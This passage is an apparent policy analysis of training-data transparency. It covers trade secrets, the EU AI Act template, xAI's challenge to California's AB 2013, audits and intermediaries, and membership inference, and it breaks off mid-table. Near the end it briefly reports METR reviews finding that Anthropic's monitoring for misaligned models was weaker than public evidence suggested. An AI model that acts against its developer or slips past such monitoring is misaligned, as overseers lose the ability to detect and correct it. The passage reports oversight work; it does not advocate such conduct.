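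Nobody outside the company normally sees the whole list of domains a developer has scraped, but many people see parts of it. GPTBot and ClaudeBot identify themselves to the sites they visit, so site owners can find them in their server logs. Competitors also crawl much of the same web. If a developer publishes 100,000 domains and a competitor has already scraped 97,000 of them, the competitor gets 3,000 new sites to consider, but can't tell which of them improved the model or even survived filtering. xAI's own example is a developer that takes legal texts from Justia or the Government Publishing Office as well as from the courts' websites. Justia and the Government Publishing Office both have well-known public sites that anyone building a legal model would probably check.

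Some licensing deals for training data are public because the companies announced them, as OpenAI did with the *Financial Times* and News Corp. An unannounced deal is more likely to qualify as a trade secret, because a competitor that learned of it could seek a license to the same archive or offer more money for exclusive rights. Knowing the price would help the competitor even more, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose it.

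To decide how much of each kind of data to use, developers train many small models on different mixes, which is expensive. A competitor that knew the exact proportions could skip many of those experiments. Rough proportions are less sensitive. Meta published them by subject for Llama 3, and outsiders can sometimes estimate them. In 2024, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues estimated which languages were in the data used to build tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They did this by examining the order in which each tokenizer merges letters into longer pieces. They estimated that 39 percent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. A developer may use different data for the tokenizer and the model, so such estimates are only a clue to the model's proportions.

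Everyone in the industry knows that developers filter training data by removing duplicates and scoring pages for quality, and open projects publish working code. But the exact thresholds, the examples used to train a classifier and records of what didn't work can all be secret and valuable. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company with a new rule of thumb for curating data. The company could disclose that it curates its data without revealing the rule.

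### How the Commission weighed secrecy

Recital 107 of the AI Act required the European Commission to take trade secrets into account, so the Commission set a different level of detail for each source of training data. The table compares these levels with a rough judgement of how strong the case for secrecy is.

| Information | Case for secrecy | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Weak | Names and links for large ones |
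| Scraped domains | Weak to moderate | Names of the top 10 percent, fewer for small companies |
| Licensed sources | Moderate, or none if announced | Whether the developer has licences, and for which modalities |
| Proportions of the mix | Strong if exact, weaker if rough | Only a broad size range for each modality |
| Filtering methods | Strong for exact rules, weak for a general description | A general account of how the developer removed illegal content |

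The Commission mostly requires less detail where the case for secrecy is stronger, but it also protected some information that needed little protection. Developers don't have to name publishers even when they have announced the deals, and they can report the size of their training data in very broad ranges. xAI argues that competitors could use the size of its datasets to find gaps in their own, but a single total can't show them what is missing. Meta disclosed such a total for Llama 3, about 15 trillion tokens.

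Open Future argues that trade secrecy can't be a blanket excuse for withholding information about training data. The directive supports this view, because each piece of information has to meet its conditions, so one valuable filter doesn't make everything else about a dataset secret. The directive also leaves in force EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. A developer therefore probably can't withhold its list of top domains just by calling it secret, since the Commission had already considered secrecy when it decided to require the list.

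Developers argue that a list of sources reveals their strategy. xAI says that disclosure "hands competitors a roadmap" and that competitors would immediately acquire whatever they lacked. This is plausible for a short list of carefully chosen sources, but less so for a list of 100,000 domains.

### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently stop the state from enforcing it, according to Goodwin (2026). In January 2026, the company also requested a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit.

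xAI's main claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984. xAI argues that publication destroys a trade secret completely, so a law that compels it is a "per se" taking, much as if the state had seized a piece of land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument over a trade secret.

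As a fallback, xAI argues that the law is a regulatory taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property. The outcome in *Monsanto* depended heavily on that expectation. The company had given a federal agency test data on its pesticides, and the Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such expectation for data submitted before or after that period.

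xAI says it began building models in early 2023 and could not have foreseen a bill that appeared in January 2024. That argument suits Grok-1, which it released in November 2023, much better than Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out after California had enacted the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that covering older models could strengthen the claim. But information about an old model is also less useful to competitors today. Unless xAI still relies on the same sources and methods, it would suffer the least damage where its expectation of secrecy was most reasonable.

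xAI claims that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly courts review the law. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a close fit between the law and that interest. Rules about commercial speech usually need only serve a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts can be even more lenient when a company has to state uncontroversial facts about its product. xAI argues that strict scrutiny applies because the state dictates what it must disclose and exempts some kinds of system. It adds that consumers care about how well a model works, which its published test results already show.

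xAI also argues that the law is too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and the company says it can't tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. However, he rejected California's claim that xAI had no standing to sue (PPC Land, 2026). He found the threat of enforcement credible because xAI had published only a limited statement and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

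On the takings claim, the judge accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified any. The company acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret in a public filing would destroy its secrecy, but courts can accept confidential details under seal, so this risk doesn't fully explain why xAI offered so few details.

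The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on certain medical data. xAI had also accused the state of trying to influence its model's opinions, and cited a phrase about biased data. The judge noted that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, not a legislator.

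The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under the intermediate test for commercial speech, but an injunction requires that a win be likely. More evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law goes further than it needs to.

On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and that the law's list of topics clarifies "high-level summary". It is still unsettled whether developers must also describe data they used in development but not in training.

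The judge decided only that xAI had not shown, on early evidence, that it would probably win, not that AB 2013 is constitutional. The law firm Jones Walker stresses the same point, and Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) write in *Trade Secrets 2026* that any of the three challenges might still succeed.

### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In its opening brief it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI still hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish, according to Popular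 AI. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors.

At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law is weak on this point because it requires disclosure on at least twelve topics and sets no maximum.

The Ninth Circuit is considering only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and it had not ruled by late November. The district court has paused its proceedings during the appeal. The pause delays the evidence that Judge Bernal found missing, about xAI's actual datasets and how useful the summaries are to consumers. The law remains in force, and California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce it.

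### Useful disclosures and harmless ones

California's supporters defend AB 2013 partly by stressing how little it requires. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) write in their brief that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. But they also write that parents care whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images. Parents could learn this only if the developer named its datasets.

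Hattingh's defence of the law has the same problem. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any secrets, but hopes that outsiders could use it to assess the risk of data poisoning or leaked test questions. They would need much more detail to do that, and would often have to search the data itself.

xAI has to argue that the same facts are very valuable to competitors and nearly worthless to consumers. This isn't a contradiction, since an engineer can use a list of sources in ways that most customers can't. But journalists and researchers can interpret the list for those customers. xAI also maintains that its own published statement reveals no trade secrets, and its objection to several of the law's topics applies only if they require more than a yes or no. On its own account, then, the danger depends on how much more California demands.

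Sokhansanj expects xAI's claim to weaken substantially if California accepts statements as general as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Accepting them could save the state's law, but statements that general help few readers. Requiring more detail would help more readers but also strengthen xAI's case.

This trade-off is sharper for some facts than for others. The date when a developer stopped collecting data shows users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and hardly helps a competitor. The names of large public datasets are also useful to researchers without revealing much. The exact mix of data is more useful to competitors than to the public. A bias auditor may need to know whether Spanish makes up 2 or 20 percent of the text, but only a competitor would care much whether it is 19.3 or 20.1. Lawmakers could get more useful disclosures while exposing few secrets if they required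 specific facts, such as the cutoff date and approximate proportions, instead of a "high-level summary" of everything.

The label on a cola in the United States lists sugar and caramel colour, but the maker can write "natural flavors" for the part that makes its recipe distinctive. Massachusetts went further and required cigarette makers to report every ingredient in each brand in order of quantity. In 2002, a federal appeals court held in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* that this was an unconstitutional taking, and xAI relies on that case. Supporters of AB 2013 call it an ingredient label, but the ruling shows that this comparison doesn't settle the argument in California's favour.

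AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, lets developers redact them from public documents. A similar exception in AB 2013 would weaken xAI's case, but developers could overuse it unless someone checked their redactions.

### Does disclosure help competition?

The European Commission lists fair competition as a reason for disclosure, whereas xAI argues that because AB 2013 benefits its competitors, the law has no valid public purpose. But helping competitors can also help the public by giving customers more good models to choose from. Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls transparency a prerequisite for competition. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that laws like AB 2013 can break large technology companies' "information monopolies". Whether disclosure has these effects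 depends on what developers have to reveal.

Distillation means training a model on another model's output. A developer that discloses it alerts the company whose model it copied, which may have prohibited the practice. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers from using its models' output to build competing models. Other companies learn little that they could copy, because distillation is a well-known technique. But if a newcomer distilled a dominant company's model, disclosure would protect the dominant company's investment and make it harder for the newcomer to catch up.

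Disclosing the use of customer data mainly helps customers. It lets a law firm avoid a chatbot that trains on the firm's conversations, which gives developers a reason to compete on privacy. The developer loses little by disclosing this, because the data's value comes from exclusive access rather than secrecy. For example, xAI is publicly known to train Grok on posts from X, Musk's social network, but knowing this doesn't give a competitor the same access to those posts.

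A competitor can copy a curation method just by knowing what it is. Suppose a developer spends $20 million testing 400 ways to filter web pages and finds one that makes training 10 percent cheaper. If it has to publish the method immediately, competitors get the same saving for free, and the developer has less reason to pay for more tests. If it keeps the method secret, each competitor has to repeat the tests or do without, which is hardest on newcomers with little money. Developers of open models often publish their methods, but a company that makes its money from a closed model has more to lose by publishing. Neither the EU template nor the text of AB 2013 expressly requires enough detail to copy a filter.

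### Costs for small developers

A small developer may depend on one good source. If a start-up that builds a model for vets has to name the clinics that supplied its records, a large competitor can offer those clinics ten times as much for exclusive rights. A company with hundreds of suppliers wouldn't suffer much from losing one. California's law exposes the start-up more than the EU template does, because its disclosure requirement covers the "sources or owners" of datasets, while the template lets developers keep their licensors' names private.

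Paperwork also takes a larger share of a small budget. If a summary costs $15,000 in staff time, that is 3 percent of a $500,000 project but only 0.015 percent of a $100 million one. AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, as Popular AI notes. It also covers a firm that substantially modifies someone else's model, even if the firm knows little about the original data. The EU lets smaller companies list fewer domains, which mainly helps them keep more of their sources private. It saves them little work, because once a developer has ranked its domains, publishing 100,000 names is hardly more work than publishing 1,000.

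Small developers of open models wrote many of the best EU summaries, but their experience is a poor guide to the burden on a small company with a closed model, which would have published less beforehand. Such a company would also find it harder than a large one to defend a trade secret. xAI could hire two law firms and take its case to a federal appeals court, but a start-up that thought California was demanding too much might have to disclose the information or stay out of the state.

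## Can each reader be given only what that reader needs?

A start-up that has to publish the names of its data suppliers gives them to the competitor most likely to outbid it. It could give the same names to a regulator at much less risk. Publication causes many of the conflicts between the purposes of disclosure, because authors, auditors, competitors and attackers all read the same page. Developers and regulators could treat them differently in three ways:

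- Tiered access gives readers different amounts of information. The public might learn which datasets a developer used, while companies that build on the model also learn how it filtered them.
- Staged disclosure gives readers information at different times. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell the maker first and publish the details 90 days later.
- Auditor-only access lets an independent examiner see confidential data and publish only conclusions, as an accountant does with a company's books.

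A developer can disclose different information to different readers at different times. Before release, it could show a safety assessor the virology papers it had removed from the training data. On release day, it could publish the error rates of the filter that removed them, but it would never publish the list of papers.

### The tiers the AI Act already has

Dehshiri divides the AI Act's rules on training data into "a deep, confidential stream for regulators" and a shallow one for the public. A third stream, in between, is for companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products.

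| Who gets it | What it covers about the training data | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (Article 53(1)(d) and the template) | Kinds of source, large public datasets, most-scraped domains | When the model goes on the market |
| Companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | The type of data, where it came from, and how the developer curated it | Once they plan to use the model |
| The AI Office and national authorities (Annex XI) | All of the Annex XII information, plus the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, how it looked for unsuitable sources, and its methods for detecting bias | On request |

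Curation includes cleaning and filtering, so a recruitment firm should be able to learn something from its supplier that the public template leaves out. But developers may protect trade secrets in what they tell such customers, and they have good reason to keep it general, because a competitor can also become a customer.

Annex XI adds the most for bias auditors and safety evaluators, but it covers methods more than results. A developer could accurately report that it had compared the number of pages about men with the number about women without saying what it found. Neither annex requires a list of works, so an official with the complete file still couldn't tell a novelist whether her book was in the data.

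Article 91 lets the European Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, as it did in August. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can demand access to the model, including its source code.

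Article 92 doesn't mention training data. For high-risk systems such as recruitment software, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training datasets where they need it. The Commission could argue that a general-purpose model's training dataset counts as "additional information" under Article 91, but a developer would probably contest a request for the entire dataset.

Article 78 requires officials and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep information confidential. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This protects developers' secrets well, but it means the AI Office can't simply forward a useful document to an author or a university. Privacy regulators can go further on behalf of individuals. As Dehshiri points out, the GDPR gives them their own powers to demand documents from a developer,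 and anyone who complains to them can cite the public summary as evidence.

The Act therefore has tiers for the public, customers and regulators, but none for authors, researchers or outside auditors.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has a system for giving researchers confidential data from technology companies. The system, set out in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

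A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also show that the project needs the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be suitable. The regulator decides within a further 15 days. For sensitive material, the researcher may have to work in a secure environment where she can analyse the data but not download it.

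Two features of this system would suit training data well. First, the regulator chooses the researcher, so a platform can't reserve access for friendly academics. Second, a trade-secret claim leads to negotiation over how to provide access, whereas under the EU's training-data template it mostly leads to a vaguer answer.

But Article 40 covers only research on systemic risks in the EU and how platforms reduce them, so it doesn't give researchers a general right to see what an AI model was trained on. A freelance journalist who isn't affiliated with a research organisation couldn't apply for the confidential data. The law dates from 2022, but the detailed rules for access to confidential data took effect only in October 2025. Just over five weeks later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data, which another paragraph of Article 40 covers.

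### Locked rooms in the OpenAI lawsuits

Lawyers have already inspected OpenAI's training data without the public seeing it. In 2024, a group of authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman agreed on an inspection procedure with the company in their California copyright lawsuit. OpenAI would put the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a secure room at its San Francisco office. The authors' lawyers and experts would sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and other recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

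In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for searching its training data. The newspapers' experts and lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results stored on one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers told the court they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspapers had requested.

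These inspections show that outsiders can search a very large dataset without the developer publishing it, but also how much they depend on the developer's equipment. An independent host would have prevented this accident, although the developer would have had to trust the host with the data.

Few people can afford to inspect training data through a lawsuit. *The New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024. The lawyers also see the data only for their own case, so a bias auditor can't use their work. The European Parliament's proposal for a trusted intermediary would be cheaper for a single author.

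### An intermediary between authors and developers

Parliament suggested that developers could report their sources to a body such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers trade marks and designs. It left most of the details open, but in one possible version the developer would give the office an itemised list. A novelist would then prove her identity and submit her titles, and the office would tell her which of them appeared on the list, with the source and date. Competitors and the public would not see the list.

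This has two advantages over having owners send requests directly to developers. The novelist wouldn't have to rely on the developer to search properly, and she could ask without revealing to the developer that she might sue.

The office has some experience with copyright. It runs a database of orphan works, whose owners nobody can find, and another of works no longer on sale. But the EU has no general copyright register, so the office would need another way to check ownership. Without one, a competitor could pose as the owner of 50,000 websites and reconstruct much of the developer's list. Notifying every owner automatically, as Parliament's preamble suggests, would be much harder. Even with ISBNs and publishers' records, the administrator of the Anthropic settlement had to search several sources to find the owners of fewer than half a million books.

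Matulionyte, writing in the University of New Hampshire's law review, proposes a general duty for developers to make training data transparent enough for copyright holders to exercise their rights. Developers could choose how to meet this duty from options listed in an industry code. They might publish a dataset that contains no secrets or personal data, have a confidential dataset certified, or provide a summary and answer copyright holders' requests.

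The duty would also fall on more companies. Whoever compiles a dataset would record, as far as reasonable, each item's source, owner and licence. Whoever trains the model would record which data they used and how they processed it. Both would pass their records to the company that sells the model. Matulionyte would pair these duties with a practical way to buy licences. Developers that made reasonable efforts to follow the rules would then owe no damages for remaining infringements, though they might have to pay licence fees or remove works.

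The records are the best part of this plan, because every other kind of access depends on them. Letting developers choose the method is riskier, since a company worried about lawsuits would probably choose the least revealing one. Owners could complain that a method was ineffective, but they may struggle to prove it if they can't find out whether a developer used their work.

Matulionyte herself explains why authors might not trust certification. A certifier can't check the rights in billions of items when many have no named owner, and copyright law differs between countries. Only a court can finally settle whether a disputed use was legal. In countries that protect an author's right to be named, a writer may want to know that her book was used, even under a licence. A certifier could avoid some of these problems by confirming facts instead of legality, for example that a developer copied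 a page on 3 May and that the site had an opt-out in place that day.

### Auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much broader system, in which private auditors would examine a developer's safety and security as a whole. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives the auditor more confidential information, including parts of the training data, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

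The auditors would protect secrets much as the lawyers in the OpenAI cases did, for example by letting only some team members see certain documents, and only on the company's premises. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion held, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. That would suit training data, because a finding about one version of a dataset is weak evidence about the next.

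These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, so they suit dangerous-capability assessments but are poorly suited to copyright. An auditor could report that a developer's virology filter worked without checking whether the developer had paid for the papers. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from more demand for audits. Their case for private auditors therefore deserves close scrutiny, though people who do this work also know best what access it needs.

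### The White House commitments

Outside audits are now official US policy, but only as a voluntary promise. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the plan "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it.

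The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

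None of the published commitments mentions training data. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor might examine data filtering as part of a safety review, but the company could decline to show it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

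### Who could receive what

The table below is a synthesis of the needs and risks of each purpose. No law or proposal contains the whole arrangement.

| Purpose | Recipient | Level of detail | Timing | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The owner, through an intermediary | Whether the developer used her works, with source and date | Notice of crawling before training; answers on request | Proof of ownership; the full list stays confidential |
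| Data protection | The person concerned; privacy regulators | That person's own data; samples for regulators | Notice before training; answers on request | Identity checks; no searches for other people |
| Bias audits | An independent auditor; the public | A large sample for the auditor; totals for the public | After filtering and before release | Secure access; very small groups merged; sensitive labels deleted |
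| Research | The public; vetted researchers | Names of large datasets and rough proportions; samples for approved projects | At release, then project by project | A regulator chooses the researchers, who must publish their results |
| Competition | The public; the AI Office | Use of customer data and of other companies' models | At release | Curation methods and exact proportions stay secret |
| Building on the model | Customers | Languages, main gaps and a general account of filtering | Before they adopt the model | Contracts that limit reuse |
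| Dangerous capabilities | Vetted safety assessors; the public | Filter rules and removed documents for assessors; error rates for the public | Before release for assessors; at release for the public | On-site access; a deadline for deciding what to publish |

Under this arrangement, the woman in Ghent who wrote about her brother's illness could find out whether a developer had used her post, but her brother's employer couldn't. An auditor could count the post, but a competitor or a fraudster would not learn from the developer that the forum existed.

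Some entries would need changes in the law. The AI Act's exception for bias testing may not let a hired auditor receive sensitive labels. The auditor might have to work with labels that stay under the developer's control, or the EU could amend the exception to cover auditors explicitly.

Restricted access also can't remove the conflict over liability. Even if only the sister sees the answer, she is the person who might sue, so a developer that fears her claim has as much reason to avoid a private answer as a public one. The row on copyright therefore needs either a legal duty to answer or a limit on damages, such as the one Matulionyte suggests.

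### What a reviewer can learn from withheld material

METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, has seen confidential material at several AI companies. Its reviews concern safety in general, not training data, but they offer a rare chance to compare what an insider could conclude with what the public could.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on catastrophic risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the internal version for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples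 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples changed METR's view of one safeguard, the monitoring, but not its conclusion about the overall risk. Someone who read only the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much. A public summary of training data could mislead readers in the same way. A developer might truthfully write that it filters out pirated books, while its internal records show that the filter misses a third of them.

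METR's access for this review was limited to the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither.

A deeper assessment followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive confidential data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning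 threshold.

### Conclusions the public cannot check

These redactions raise the most obvious objection to auditor-only access. If METR can't show its best evidence, readers have to take its word. An author who already distrusts developers may see little reason to trust someone who examines their training data but can't show her the evidence.

METR tells readers what kind of evidence is missing. It has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing parts. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR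 saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Statements like these don't let a reader check the conclusion, but they show how much of it rests on trust. An auditor of training data could show this too, for example by publishing the sample size, search method and counts, and withholding only the documents.

A second auditor would help too. If each auditor has a 10 percent chance of missing a problem and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But neither will catch a dataset that the developer leaves out of the files it shows them.

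For many questions, the realistic alternative to a confidential audit is an unaudited statement by the developer, which the public can't check either. An audit is an improvement in those cases, but audits would make disclosure worse if developers used them to justify withholding information they could safely publish, such as the names of large public datasets.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

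In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building where some of those employees also work. An accountant with similar ties to a client might not be allowed to audit that client.

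Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) wrote that a section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's later reviews contained further criticism, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish them. This is good evidence that social ties haven't kept METR from disagreeing with the company, but it can't show whether METR would be as frank about a finding that threatened a major product launch.

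The terms have also improved. In October, a month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto the risk analysis they published. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company also provided computers and office space. But Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, so Gyges's objection about authority still applies.

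Accounting shows how a financial relationship can affect an auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress restricted the other services auditors could provide to companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

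An auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules for auditors under the White House accord, partly to keep careless audit firms from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has an interest in such rules, but this kind of undercutting plausibly does happen when customers choose their own auditors. A regulator would address the problem more directly by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the developer.

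### Using a secret finding in court

An accurate, independent audit can still be useless to an author. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer respected 98 percent of opt-outs. If 500 million pages carried an opt-out, the developer ignored 10 million of them, and a photographer can't tell from the audit whether hers was one of those. Even if the auditor knows, a confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from telling her or testifying.

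The photographer needs an answer about her own work, and she needs to be free to use that answer. An intermediary could give her a certificate stating that her photograph was in the dataset, where it came from and when the developer copied it. The law would have to make the certificate valid evidence and let a judge order the release of the underlying records. Courts can keep such records confidential, as they did in the OpenAI cases, so she could prove her claim without making the rest of the dataset public.

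Developers would object that this turns the intermediary into an investigator for people who want to sue them, and to some extent it would. But if the intermediary could never help anyone sue, copyright owners would need expensive litigation just to find out whether they had a case. General audit findings don't carry the same risk for developers, so the law could keep those findings out of damages claims while allowing individual certificates.

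### Security and staff

A regulator that held the itemised training-data lists of thirty developers would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole companies' unpublished results. Traders used the results to make more than $4.1 million, according to the agency. In 2020, hackers stole confidential documents about a COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency and later leaked some of them online. A stolen list could expose private individuals' web pages as well as trade secrets.

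The safest option is for each developer to keep its own records in a secure system instead of pooling the data. The intermediary could send questions to each system and inspect it from time to time. A hacker would then have to break into thirty systems instead of one to get all the data. But outsiders would again depend on the developer's machines, as they did in the New York case. A sensible compromise might be for the developer to hold the full dataset while the regulator holds a protected log of searches and answers, so that nobody could lose or alter the results unnoticed. The list of removed virology papers is dangerous enough that assessors should see it only on site.

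Staff are harder to find. The European unit that gained the new enforcement powers in August had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If two people needed a month to check the data behind each of the 126 published or missing summaries on the AI Accountability Lab's list, the work would take 21 person-years, more than half of the unit's working time for a year. The unit also has to deal with cyberattacks and other systemic risks.

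Answering individual requests could take even more staff. The Anthropic settlement involved nearly 600,000 potential claimants. At ten minutes each, answering them by hand would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 60 full-time employees. An intermediary would therefore have to automate most answers and use its staff for disputes.

Developers could pay for this through fees, much as trade-mark applicants pay for the EU Intellectual Property Office. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts under Article 92, although few people have the right skills and AI companies pay them very well.

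Regulators don't have to check every answer. Suppose a developer could save €1 million by hiding a dataset, but faced a 10 percent chance of an inspection and a €15 million fine. Hiding the dataset would then cost it €1.5 million on average. This deters the developer only if inspectors would find the missing dataset.

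## Can claims about training data be checked without publishing the data?

A regulator that inspects a developer's files can miss a dataset that the developer left out. The regulator can also test the finished model for traces of a particular text, but such tests rarely give a reliable answer about a single document. Cryptographic records made during training can prove much more, but only if the developer agrees to keep them.

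### Testing the finished model

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training on a text usually raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. A text whose tokens have unusually high probabilities may therefore have been in the training data. In the simplest version of the test, the tester averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and checks whether the result is above a threshold.

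Almost any model can predict some texts well, such as a standard software licence. A better test therefore also uses a reference model, which is similar but did not train on the text. If both models predict the text well, it is probably just predictable, but if only the tested model does, that model probably trained on it. The tester has to find or train the reference model and also needs the token probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

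A lower threshold catches more of the texts the developer used but wrongly flags more of the others. Suppose a test catches 10 percent of used texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of unused ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 texts.

| Chance of use before the test | Used texts flagged | Unused texts flagged | Chance of use after a positive result | Chance of use after a negative result |
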